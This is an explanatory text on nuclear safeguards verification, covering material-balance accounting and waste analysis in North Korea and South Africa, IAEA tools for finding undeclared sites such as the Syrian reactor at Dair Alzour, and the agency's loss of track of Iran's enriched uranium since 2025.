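Göttsche's group works on reprocessing waste, whose mixture of isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and how long ago it came out. In one computer test, a state declares a campaign from 10 years ago and conceals one from 30 years ago that made purer weapons plutonium. Waste from both is stored in one tank. The program calculates the waste that each of thousands of possible histories would leave, and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that fit the measurements of five isotopes.

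The program recovered the dates of both campaigns, how heavily each had used its fuel, and the proportions of the mixture. When the researchers also gave it the details of the declared campaign, the uncertainty about the hidden one fell by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. But in this simplified case the program searched for exactly two campaigns, and the declared details were true. A false declaration could bias the estimate of what the state had hidden. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) develops the method using ratios between isotopes of the same element. Göttsche expects the full set of techniques to take at least another decade to develop and test.

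### North Korea, 1992–93

The IAEA had already used waste to test a declaration in North Korea, using far fewer isotopes. In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported a single reprocessing campaign, in 1990, which separated 84 grams of plutonium (often rounded to 90) from some damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. It said the rest of the original fuel was still in the reactor.

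Inspectors found that 2.4 per cent of the plutonium was plutonium-240, an isotope that builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. The figure for the waste was about 2.25 per cent. Plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should match, so at least some of the waste had come from other fuel.

The age of the samples provided another check. One plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. North Korea had declared one reprocessing campaign, but the samples indicated three, according to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019).

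The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of plutonium that it had not declared, but could not determine how many. Reprocessing all the fuel in the Yongbyon reactor would have yielded about 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity and nearly a hundred times the declared amount. But North Korea might have reprocessed only part of that fuel, or used fuel from a nearby Soviet-supplied research reactor.

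A few samples were enough to show that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium production was false, but the IAEA needed much more access to work out the true figure. It asked to visit two sites that it suspected of holding more waste, which might have settled the question, and in 1993 it invoked its power to demand a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the agency never fully reconstructed how much plutonium the country had made.

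A neutrino detector outside the fence might have helped, because waste from reprocessing emits neutrinos, which shielding cannot stop. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* reports that a one-tonne detector 25 metres away could detect the waste from a full reactor core in one to two years. At 100 metres, with the reactor running nearby, the same detector would need 50 to 200 years, so inspectors would have to know almost exactly where the waste was.

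### South Africa after dismantlement

South Africa cooperated in nearly every way that North Korea refused to, and gave the IAEA thousands of pages of records. It had already dismantled its six bombs, so inspectors checked its stock of highly enriched uranium against the production history of the plant that made it.

The main difficulty was determining how much uranium-235 was in the tails. Whatever uranium-235 goes into an enrichment plant must come out in either the product or the tails, so an error in the estimate for the tails carries over to the estimate for the product. South Africa had about 370 tonnes of tails in some 600 cylinders and had kept poor records of their contents. If the estimate of their average uranium-235 content was off by 0.1 percentage points, the estimate for the bomb material would be off by 370 kilograms.

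According to Göttsche, South Africa calculated that the uncertainty from this source was 526 kilograms, while its whole declared stock was only about 500 kilograms. South Africa said the actual gap between expected and declared material was less than a fifth of the uncertainty, or under about 105 kilograms. A gap of that size was consistent with an honest declaration, but also with several hidden bombs.

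Measuring every cylinder would have narrowed the uncertainty, but the IAEA at first decided it was not worth the expense. It sampled some of the tails and found substantially more uranium-235 than the accounting records showed. The finding supported the IAEA's own calculations from the production records, because uranium-235 left in the tails could not have gone into bombs. The National Academies' final margin of under 25 kilograms is hard to reconcile with the much larger figures Göttsche reports.

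Inspectors took several years to measure all the waste, and only then stated that the highly enriched uranium was fully accounted for. South Africa also gave them records of the uranium components in its weapons, which helped to show that there had been no seventh bomb. Verification took this much work even though the programme was one of the smallest ever to produce a nuclear weapon and the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

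### The most that could be missing

A material balance gives inspectors an upper bound:

most that could be missing = highest plausible production − lowest plausible use and losses − stock found

Reported losses need as much scrutiny as reported production. A state can report its production honestly and still hide plutonium by claiming that it went into waste or was used in a bomb test. Göttsche notes that researchers have concentrated on production and still need to develop methods for checking such claims.

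The National Academies judge that a state could confidently hide only about a fifth of the accounting uncertainty. They reason from the example of a state with 100 tonnes of material, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tonnes with 95 per cent confidence. If the state hides 0.4 tonnes, its declaration has a 94 per cent chance of falling within the inspectors' margin. If it hides 2 tonnes, the chance is only even, because the inspectors' error is as likely to expose the shortfall as to conceal it. If it hides 4 tonnes, its declaration will almost certainly fall outside the margin. The 0.4 tonnes it could confidently hide is still 50 significant quantities.

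The same percentage uncertainty represents far more material in a large programme than in a small one. In 2005 the National Academies assumed uncertainties of 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium, which came to about 2,000 significant quantities in Russia, 1,400 in the United States, 40 in China and one in India. They judged that Russia or the United States could hide enough material for several hundred weapons without material accounting revealing it, and India enough for one or two at most. The percentage may also be higher for large programmes, because they tend to be old and to have their worst records from the years when production was expanding fastest.

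Several hundred hidden weapons matter less when each side openly has thousands. If the United States and Russia agreed to keep 300 each, the accounting error could be as large as the permitted arsenal, and either side might refuse to make further cuts until the error was smaller. The method is already useful for small programmes. Göttsche's rough figures for North Korea, with errors of 10 per cent on plutonium and 20 per cent on highly enriched uranium, leave an uncertainty of about seven warheads.

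Estimating the number of warheads from a plutonium stock requires knowing how much plutonium each warhead contains, which governments keep secret. Suppose a state declares 500 kilograms of plutonium, all of it in 100 weapons. If each weapon contains 4 kilograms instead of 5, the remaining 100 kilograms is enough for 25 more weapons, and the plutonium total would still balance.

The bound also covers only the plants in the calculation. Graphite from a known reactor contains no trace of what a secret one produced, so inspectors still have to look for undeclared plants. If a balance comes up 60 kilograms short, the calculation doesn't show why. The plutonium could be in a barn, in the pipes of a closed factory or in a badly labelled waste drum, or the state may never have made it.

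## How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared sites

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked what a state had declared and hardly looked for anything else. Iraq had declared two research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year, checked the fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment and a bomb design, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

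After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and then abandoned them, so Western analysts were mostly watching for purchases of centrifuge parts. Iraq's main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, had made only a few hundred grams of low-enriched uranium, but a second plant was under construction. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, and inspectors eventually found more than 20.

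The IAEA's comprehensive agreement with Iraq covered both declared and undeclared material, but it gave inspectors routine access only to agreed points inside declared facilities. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the inspections and sampling under such agreements as checks against states' declarations. The IAEA also based its inspection effort on how much material each state declared, so inspectors spent most of their time in countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Canada, Japan and West Germany.

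States could also spend years building a plant before they had to report it, because they normally had to send the IAEA a description only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. In 1992 the agency's Board of Governors asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it.

### Wider declarations and short notice

The larger reform was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a template for an optional extra agreement with each state. A state that signs one must declare not only its nuclear material but also every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its plans for the next ten years, and its manufacture and export of certain equipment. A hidden programme needs many of the same people, workshops and suppliers as a declared one, so a state that omits them has to keep many more declarations consistent with each other.

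The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, the right to visit places beyond the agreed points of routine inspection. They can go to any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. In Iraq, this would have let them enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

The protocol would not have let inspectors search the whole country. The IAEA is not allowed to check the wider declarations mechanically or systematically, and it needs a reason for most visits away from nuclear sites. At a place the state has not declared, inspectors may ask only to take environmental samples. If the state cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them by other means, such as access to a neighbouring location. The protocol also allows sampling across wide areas once the Board has approved the procedures, but the agency has never used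 this method.

### What a cloth can pick up

Environmental sampling became a regular inspection tool in 1996. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth about 10 centimetres square, seals it in two bags and sends it to a laboratory. Plants that process uranium release particles too small to see, and some remain in cracks and on ledges after cleaning.

A uranium oxide particle one micrometre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram, but it contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure their isotopes. In one method, analysts put the particles on a plastic film and irradiate them in a reactor. Atoms of uranium-235 split and leave tracks in the film. The analysts use these tracks to choose particles, then sort the atoms by mass in a mass spectrometer. Another method scans the whole sample with a beam of ions, which knocks atoms off each particle for measurement.

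Measuring particles one at a time matters because an average can hide the evidence. Suppose a cloth picks up a thousand particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90 per cent. If the laboratory dissolved the whole cloth, the average uranium-235 content would rise only from 0.72 to 0.81 per cent. Measuring the enriched particle separately would show that highly enriched uranium had been in the building, or had at least touched something brought into it.

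In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA compared them with samples from parts supplied by Pakistan and concluded that the results mostly supported Iran's explanation. The particles had revealed a secret supplier, but they were not evidence that Iran had made bomb material. A few particles also cannot show how much material passed through a building.

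Sampling can find things that nobody suspected. In 2008 inspectors took routine swipes from shielded cells at a small research reactor in Damascus. The swipes contained particles of processed natural uranium of a type that Syria had not declared there (Albright and Brannan, 2009, *IAEA Report on Syria*). Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the IAEA's samples supported neither explanation. Syria then admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound. Inspectors visited the plant where Syria said the uranium had come from and found nothing inconsistent with the new account.

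### Images, purchases and tips

Since about 2000 the IAEA has been able to buy satellite images sharp enough to show single vehicles. Analysts get the most from these images when they already know where to look, because they can then compare images from different dates and follow construction month by month. An ordinary-looking building among thousands is much harder to pick out, and its owner can disguise it.

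Trade records can point to a programme before anyone knows where it is. The IAEA looks for purchases that make little sense for their stated purpose. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, while the shipping documents gave its use as acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. This evidence is suggestive, though barite has many innocent uses.

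The agency has no spies or satellites of its own, but its member states do and can pass information to it. These states choose what to share and when, and may have reasons to mislead the agency. Inspectors therefore try to confirm a tip with evidence they have gathered themselves.

### Ranking the routes to a bomb

The IAEA has a limited budget, so it must decide where to use these tools. In an acquisition path analysis, its staff list every technically plausible path by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, break each path into steps, and estimate how quickly the state could complete the path. They give priority to the paths the state could complete soonest and to steps that several paths share. The resulting plan for the country is called a state-level approach. It includes performance targets, which IAEA (2025) defines by how often and how intensively inspectors need to check.

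Syria in 2001 is a good example, though these calculations are not the agency's own. Its declared research reactor in Damascus contained about 1 kilogram of highly enriched uranium, far short of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in a significant quantity. At its power of only 30 kilowatts, the reactor would have needed about 730 years to make 8 kilograms of plutonium, by the earlier rule of one gram per megawatt-day. Both paths through the declared reactor therefore belong at the bottom of the list.

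A secret 25-megawatt reactor belongs much higher. It could make 8 kilograms of plutonium in 320 days at full power.

| Step | What Syria would need | Traces | How to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get uranium | Tens of tonnes | Mining or imports | Wider declarations, trade data |
| Make fuel | A chemical plant and metal workshop | Uranium particles | Swipes |
| Build the reactor | Years of work, hundreds of tonnes of graphite, cooling water | Construction, pipes, purchases | Satellite images, trade data |
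| Run it | 320 days at full power | 25 megawatts of waste heat | Infrared images |
| Separate the plutonium | Shielded cells and acid | Particles and radioactive gas | Swipes, air samples |
| Shape it for a bomb | A small workshop | Very few | Mostly intelligence |

Every step of a secret programme has to succeed, so inspectors need to catch only one. Construction is a much better target than the last step, which takes days and leaves little trace. If inspectors had an independent one-in-five chance of noticing the site each year, they would have a 74 per cent chance of noticing it over six years. But a disguise that fooled them in the first year would probably fool them in the next five as well, so the real chance is probably lower.

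Russia and several other states objected to this approach from about 2012. They feared that the IAEA would treat states unequally, let political judgements decide which ones to inspect, and rely on intelligence supplied by a state's rivals. Some also complained that the agency's staff had developed the approach without clear approval from member states.

In papers for the Board in 2013 and 2014, the agency answered that it pursued the same objectives in every state with the same type of agreement. Its effort would vary between states according to six factors, including the state's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation with the agency. The agency would not judge a state's intentions in its analysis, and it would check outside information before using it.

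This answers part of the objection. The size of an enrichment plant is a fact, but two officials could score a government's cooperation differently because it is partly a matter of opinion. Still, the old method was hardly more equal in practice. It distributed inspections by declared tonnage, so Iraq received very few, and inspectors in Syria would have spent their time on a reactor that needed seven centuries to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

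### Special inspections

If a state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can demand a special inspection, which may go beyond the places open to routine inspectors. This power dates from the original agreements of the 1970s, and the Board confirmed in 1992 that it covers undeclared material. The agency has used it twice. In 1992 Romania's new government invited inspectors to examine work by the previous regime, which had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. In 1993 the agency demanded visits to suspected waste sites in North Korea, which refused.

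If the IAEA demands access to a suspected site, a government with something to hide will probably refuse, and the agency can't force its way in. It then has to report the refusal to its Board, whose members must decide whether to confront the state. If they are divided, the agency has lost a public argument and still has no access. A demand also reveals which place the inspectors suspect and gives the state time to clean it. The agency has therefore generally preferred to ask for voluntary visits, which let a government agree without admitting that it had to.

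### The reactor at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large box-shaped building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Member states first told the IAEA in April 2008 that the building had allegedly been an unfinished reactor, and by then most of the evidence had gone. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), the first commercial satellite image it could obtain from after the attack was taken on 24 October and showed that large-scale clearing and levelling had already taken place. For the weeks between the attack and that image, the agency relied mainly on images from member states, and it needed those states' permission to show the images to Syria.

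On 2 May 2008 the agency asked to visit Dair Alzour and three other locations that member states had linked to it. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at the three other locations shortly afterwards. Syria let inspectors into Dair Alzour in June but did not admit them to the other three in the years that followed. By making the request, the agency had revealed to Syria which places it knew about, and it could then observe the removal of the containers only in satellite images.

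Soil samples from around the destroyed building at Dair Alzour contained particles of processed natural uranium. In an intact building these would have been strong evidence, but Syria said they had come from the Israeli missiles. Syria also said that one sample had contained three particles, while four others from within 30 metres had none. The agency judged from the particles' shape and distribution that missiles were an unlikely source. It wanted to sample the debris and the remains of the munitions to settle the question, but Syria would not show them to the agency, and Israel provided no additional information.

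The water pipes were better evidence. Images from before the attack showed them running from the river to the building and back. Syria said the pumps on the river supplied a civilian treatment plant 5 kilometres away, but the images showed no connection to that plant, and Syria built one only after the bombing. The pumps were also powerful enough to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, and a missile building would not have needed them.

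In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". Images from two member states, taken shortly after the bombing, had shown what looked like a shielded reactor hall and a pond for spent fuel. A photograph of the bombed building also suggested that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise its shape. The agency could not say what the other three locations were for. The next month the Board found Syria in breach of its obligations, and the case then stalled for more than a decade.

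Inspectors made little progress until Syria's government agreed to cooperate. In 2024, under President Bashar al-Assad, it let the agency take samples at the three related locations, and these contained uranium particles, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December. His successors agreed to unrestricted access, and in August 2026 inspectors watched an excavation expose cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The three locations had included sites for making fuel and for planned reprocessing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

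The new government also reported a site that was not on the agency's list. Inspectors there had to break through walls and crawl along narrow passages, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*. They found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*. That is roughly enough to load a reactor of this type once. The inspectors had been right about the reactor in 2011 but did not find its fuel until 15 years later.

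The Board unanimously closed the case at its September 2026 meeting. In *Syria*, a British statement to that meeting, Farrey (2026) asked for further reports on where the material had come from and urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force.

### "All nuclear material"

The IAEA's strongest finding about a country, called the broader conclusion, is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The agency draws it only for states with an Additional Protocol, after finding no sign that they have diverted declared material and "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities" (IAEA, 2025). For other states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, it can conclude at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

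| States in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement in force | 182 |
| Additional Protocol in force as well | 137 |
| Broader conclusion drawn | 75 |

These are the IAEA's figures. A 2026 statement by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, again gives 75 states with the broader conclusion, and 63 still under evaluation. The IAEA has been unable to draw even the narrower conclusion for Iran since 2025 because it has lost access to most of the declared material.

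The broader conclusion covers "all" nuclear material in a country for a single year. It rests on a search that found nothing, and the agency does not publish the probability that it would have found a hidden programme. In its 2011 report on Syria, the agency noted that it had long accepted that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible, and that it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the information available. Because the conclusion applies only to nuclear material, it does not rule out that someone in the country has worked on a bomb design using computers and ordinary explosives.

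Some states with little declared material receive even less scrutiny. An old form of agreement for such states, the small quantities protocol, suspends their duty to submit a first inventory and the IAEA's right to inspect. The agency acknowledges that this significantly affects its ability to reach a credible conclusion about them.

### Who found each site first

| Undeclared activity | Who found or revealed it first | What inspectors did |
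|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment plants, 1991 | Inspectors with post-war powers, helped by US intelligence | Mapped and dismantled the programme |
| North Korea's extra plutonium, 1992 | IAEA, through sampling | Could not establish the amount |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, 2002 | Probably foreign intelligence; an exile group made it public | Visited in 2003 |
| Libya's centrifuge programme, 2003 | US and British intelligence | Checked it after Libya admitted it |
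| South Korea's enrichment experiments, 2004 | South Korea, after adopting the Additional Protocol | Checked its account |
| Dair Alzour reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | Called it very likely in 2011, confirmed it in 2026 |
| Damascus uranium experiments, 2008 | IAEA, through routine swipes | Obtained a corrected account |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran, 2009 | US, British and French intelligence | Visited after Iran declared it |
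| Turquzabad store, Iran, 2018 | Israel | Found uranium particles in 2019 |
| Syria's uranium store, 2026 | Syria's new government reported it | Measured and sealed 73 tonnes |

Israel may have known about the last site earlier. Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* cites a report that Israeli aircraft bombed the entrances of a nuclear store called Site 99 soon after Assad fell in 2024, and says the two sites may be the same.

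The IAEA made the first discovery through its own sampling only in North Korea and Damascus, both times at places its inspectors could already visit. Intelligence services found most of the large secret plants. Once inspectors knew a site's location, they often learned a great deal, even where the state had tried to clean up. Iran tried to sanitise Turquzabad and two other locations, but the IAEA still concluded from the evidence there that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

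This record is an unfavourable test of the newer tools, because Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria had no Additional Protocol in force and Iran applied one only for limited periods. South Korea's case suggests that wider declarations can prompt a government to admit past work. None of these states had received the broader conclusion when its activities came to light, so the table provides little evidence of how reliable that conclusion is. The table also omits any programme that a government abandoned for fear of discovery and any that nobody has found.

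Inspectors who rely on intelligence learn of a site when another government decides to tell them. Israel and the United States knew about Dair Alzour before the attack. If they had told the IAEA then, inspectors could have asked to see an intact building, and Syria would have found a refusal much harder to explain. But telling the IAEA would also have warned Syria, and Israel chose to bomb the reactor before it could start.

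## Material that inspectors once counted and have lost: Iran since 2025

Inspectors had never entered the reactor at Dair Alzour before Israel destroyed it, but they knew Iran's main sites well. According to The Business Times, the IAEA inspected Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily before June 2025 and had checked nearly all of the country's most highly enriched uranium. Then Israel and the United States bombed the sites, the inspectors left, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed facilities.

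### How inspectors keep track between visits

Inspectors rely mainly on seals and cameras to keep continuity of knowledge. One common IAEA seal is a small metal capsule that closes over the ends of a wire looped through a container's lid. Anyone can cut the wire, but they can't easily hide that they did. Technicians photograph tiny scratches inside the capsule before they issue it and compare them when it comes back, so a forger would have to copy the scratches. Other seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and record when it is interrupted, so inspectors can also tell when someone opened the container.

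Cameras cover places where operators have to open and move containers for their work. They take pictures at intervals shorter than a removal would take. If removing a cylinder takes 20 minutes, a picture every 10 minutes will catch it.

Inspectors still have to return to check the seals, review the pictures and remeasure some of the material. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. By November 2026, it had missed about 17 monthly checks in Iran.

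When a seal breaks, inspectors remeasure the container. In Iran they lost access to the seals, cameras and containers at the same time, so they have only the last count. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so almost none of the stock has decayed, but people could have moved it, enriched it further or diluted it. If there were a 3 per cent chance each month that someone moved part of it unnoticed, the chance that it was all still in place after 17 months would be 60 per cent. With a monthly risk of 1 per cent, it would be 84 per cent. Inspectors have no measurements to help them choose between these figures.

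### The last count

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The estimate combines what Iran had reported by the day before, the inspectors' earlier checks, and calculations from the plants' operating records. All but 834.4 kilograms of the uranium was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas.

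| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| 60% | 440.9 | 265 |

The uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains up to 10.6 significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said it could be enough for as many as 10 bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

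Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. The other 8 kilograms contained at most a fifth of a significant quantity, so the IAEA had a reliable baseline on the day of the attack. In June 2026 it reported that it could not provide any information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

### The stock, the plant and the centrifuges

Much of the 60 per cent uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), confirms that four Iranian facilities stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent there. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most enriched material was in the tunnels, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). In June he described a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t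 confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but inspectors have not been able to check whether it has.

The IAEA has even less information about the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats think the plant is somewhere in the same tunnels. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had also been attacked. The agency offered to start by examining the design documents in Tehran, which would not have required anyone to enter a bombed site. By November Iran had still not shown it the documents.

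The agency lost track of Iran's centrifuges much earlier. Since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts and assemble and test the machines, so it cannot estimate how many Iran has. Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich its uranium from 60 per cent uranium-235 to weapons grade, usually about 90 per cent. Even if inspectors found all of the old stock in the tunnels, they would still not know how quickly Iran could enrich it further.

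### Trucks at a tunnel entrance

In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle activity around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked to check the uranium inside. The images do not show what the vehicles carried, or whether anyone was loading or unloading them.

The missing uranium is also easy to transport. The 440.9 kilograms of uranium make about 650 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which would take up some 130 litres as a solid, less than a bathtub holds. Iran would have to keep it in separate cylinders to prevent a chain reaction, but a few ordinary trucks could carry them all.

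Trucks might come to remove uranium, clear rubble or deliver supplies. Suppose regular traffic would appear in 90 per cent of cases where Iran was moving the stock, and in 60 per cent of cases where it was only doing repairs. A government that had put the chance of a move at 30 per cent should raise it to 39 per cent after seeing regular traffic. That justifies asking for an inspection, but it is far from proof that the uranium has gone.

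Images of a buried entrance would be more useful. If the earth over the entrance looked the same month after month, the earth would work as a crude seal, because no truck could get in without digging. It would be weaker than a real seal, since the tunnels might have another exit.

Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). This gives some reassurance about large construction projects, but much less about a small underground workshop.

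### From the first strikes to November 2026

The dates up to early June 2026 come from the IAEA's own reports. Several later dates come from a Persian text of its November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's Board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement |
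| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel bombs nuclear sites; the United States joins in on 22 June; inspectors stop work |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for inspections and reports, including at bombed sites |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board asks for regular reports on the uranium stock; Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
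| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again; inspectors stop work |
| 17 June 2026 | The American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum that foresees diluting the enriched uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision |
| 8 July 2026 | President Trump declares the memorandum over |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board votes to report Iran to the UN Security Council |
| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports that it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no declared material |

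Inspectors had regained some access before the second war. By late February 2026 they had visited every declared facility that the 2025 attacks had spared, except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material, but they had not entered any of the bombed ones. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports the IAEA's statement that Iran took no steps to implement the Cairo agreement before ending it. Since the attacks of 28 February, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

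The September vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), judges that the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

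### Iran's reasons and the IAEA's answer

Iran wrote to the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it set out its conditions for IAEA verification in a joint statement with China and Russia. Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster linked to Hezbollah, lists them in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026) as an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats, and credible assurances that neither will recur. Iran also points out that IAEA findings came shortly before both rounds of attacks, and accuses the United States and Israel of using them as legal cover.

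The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement is still in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Article 3 obliges Iran to cooperate, and the agency says Iran cannot make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". Article 68 requires Iran to report "without delay" when events may have led to a loss of material. The agency accepts that the situation is unprecedented and has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account. Grossi told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, but Iran does not consider this a sufficient condemnation of the strikes.

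Iran's practical argument is strongest for visits to the bombed sites, since the IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors in 2025 for their safety. It is weaker for the written report, which Iranian officials could prepare without letting anyone into a tunnel. But an honest report would reveal where the uranium is, and Iran has good reason to fear that its enemies would use it to choose targets. If Iran had secretly moved some of the uranium, it would have the same reason to refuse, and would also want to hide the move. Governments can therefore infer little about diversion from the refusal alone, though the Board can still treat the refusal as a breach.

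### Counting again

Inspectors can establish a new baseline, though they can't reconstruct what happened during the months they missed. The IAEA has asked Iran to begin with a special report on its enriched uranium and updated design information for the damaged plants. This would give inspectors specific claims to check, such as where each cylinder is and how much uranium Iran thinks it has lost. Grossi has proposed a gradual return, and he told the Security Council in October 2026 that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help.

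Once inside, inspectors would sensibly begin with the 60 per cent uranium. They could compare the cylinders' serial numbers with their own lists from before the war and examine any seals that had survived. A cylinder with its original seal intact probably still holds what it held in June 2025, and would need only a quick check. They would have to weigh the others, subtract the weight of the empty cylinder, and measure the enrichment with a radiation detector held against the wall. A laboratory could confirm the result from a sample. For each cylinder,

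uranium-235 = weight of contents × 0.675 × enrichment

where 0.675 is the share of uranium in the compound by weight. A cylinder with 25 kilograms of hexafluoride enriched to 60 per cent would contain 10.1 kilograms of uranium-235.

Inspectors need to compare amounts of uranium-235 because the total weight of uranium can change without any theft. If Iran diluted all 440.9 kilograms to 5 per cent with natural uranium, it would have about 6,100 kilograms. If it enriched the stock further, it would have a smaller amount of richer uranium and some leftover uranium. In both cases, the total uranium-235 should still match the original amount after inspectors subtract what any added natural uranium contributed.

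They would then compare their results with the plants' operating records. The records should help account for the 8 kilograms that nobody had verified and for any gas that was inside the centrifuges when the bombs fell.

Damaged material would be the hardest to count. Uranium hexafluoride that leaks from a broken cylinder reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a solid uranium compound in the dust and rubble. Samples could show that uranium enriched to 60 per cent had escaped, but not how much. Uranium behind a collapsed tunnel entrance could be intact. Inspectors could seal the entrance and put a camera outside, but they should not remove the uranium from their inventory, because Iran could dig it out later.

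With invented figures, the new account might look like this:

| Iran's 60% uranium | Uranium (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Found and measured | 350 | 8.4 |
| Behind a collapsed tunnel, according to Iran | 60 | 1.4 |
| Destroyed, according to Iran | 20 | 0.5 |
| Unexplained | 10.9 | 0.3 |

The inspectors would have measured almost 80 per cent of the stock, but the unmeasured remainder would still exceed two significant quantities. Digging out the tunnel would reduce that remainder far more than weighing the cylinders again would.

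The memorandum of June 2026 might have solved part of this problem. To supervise the dilution properly, inspectors would have had to measure the uranium as it went in, which would have restored the count while dilution eliminated the most dangerous material. This would not have accounted for any uranium that Iran failed to bring forward.

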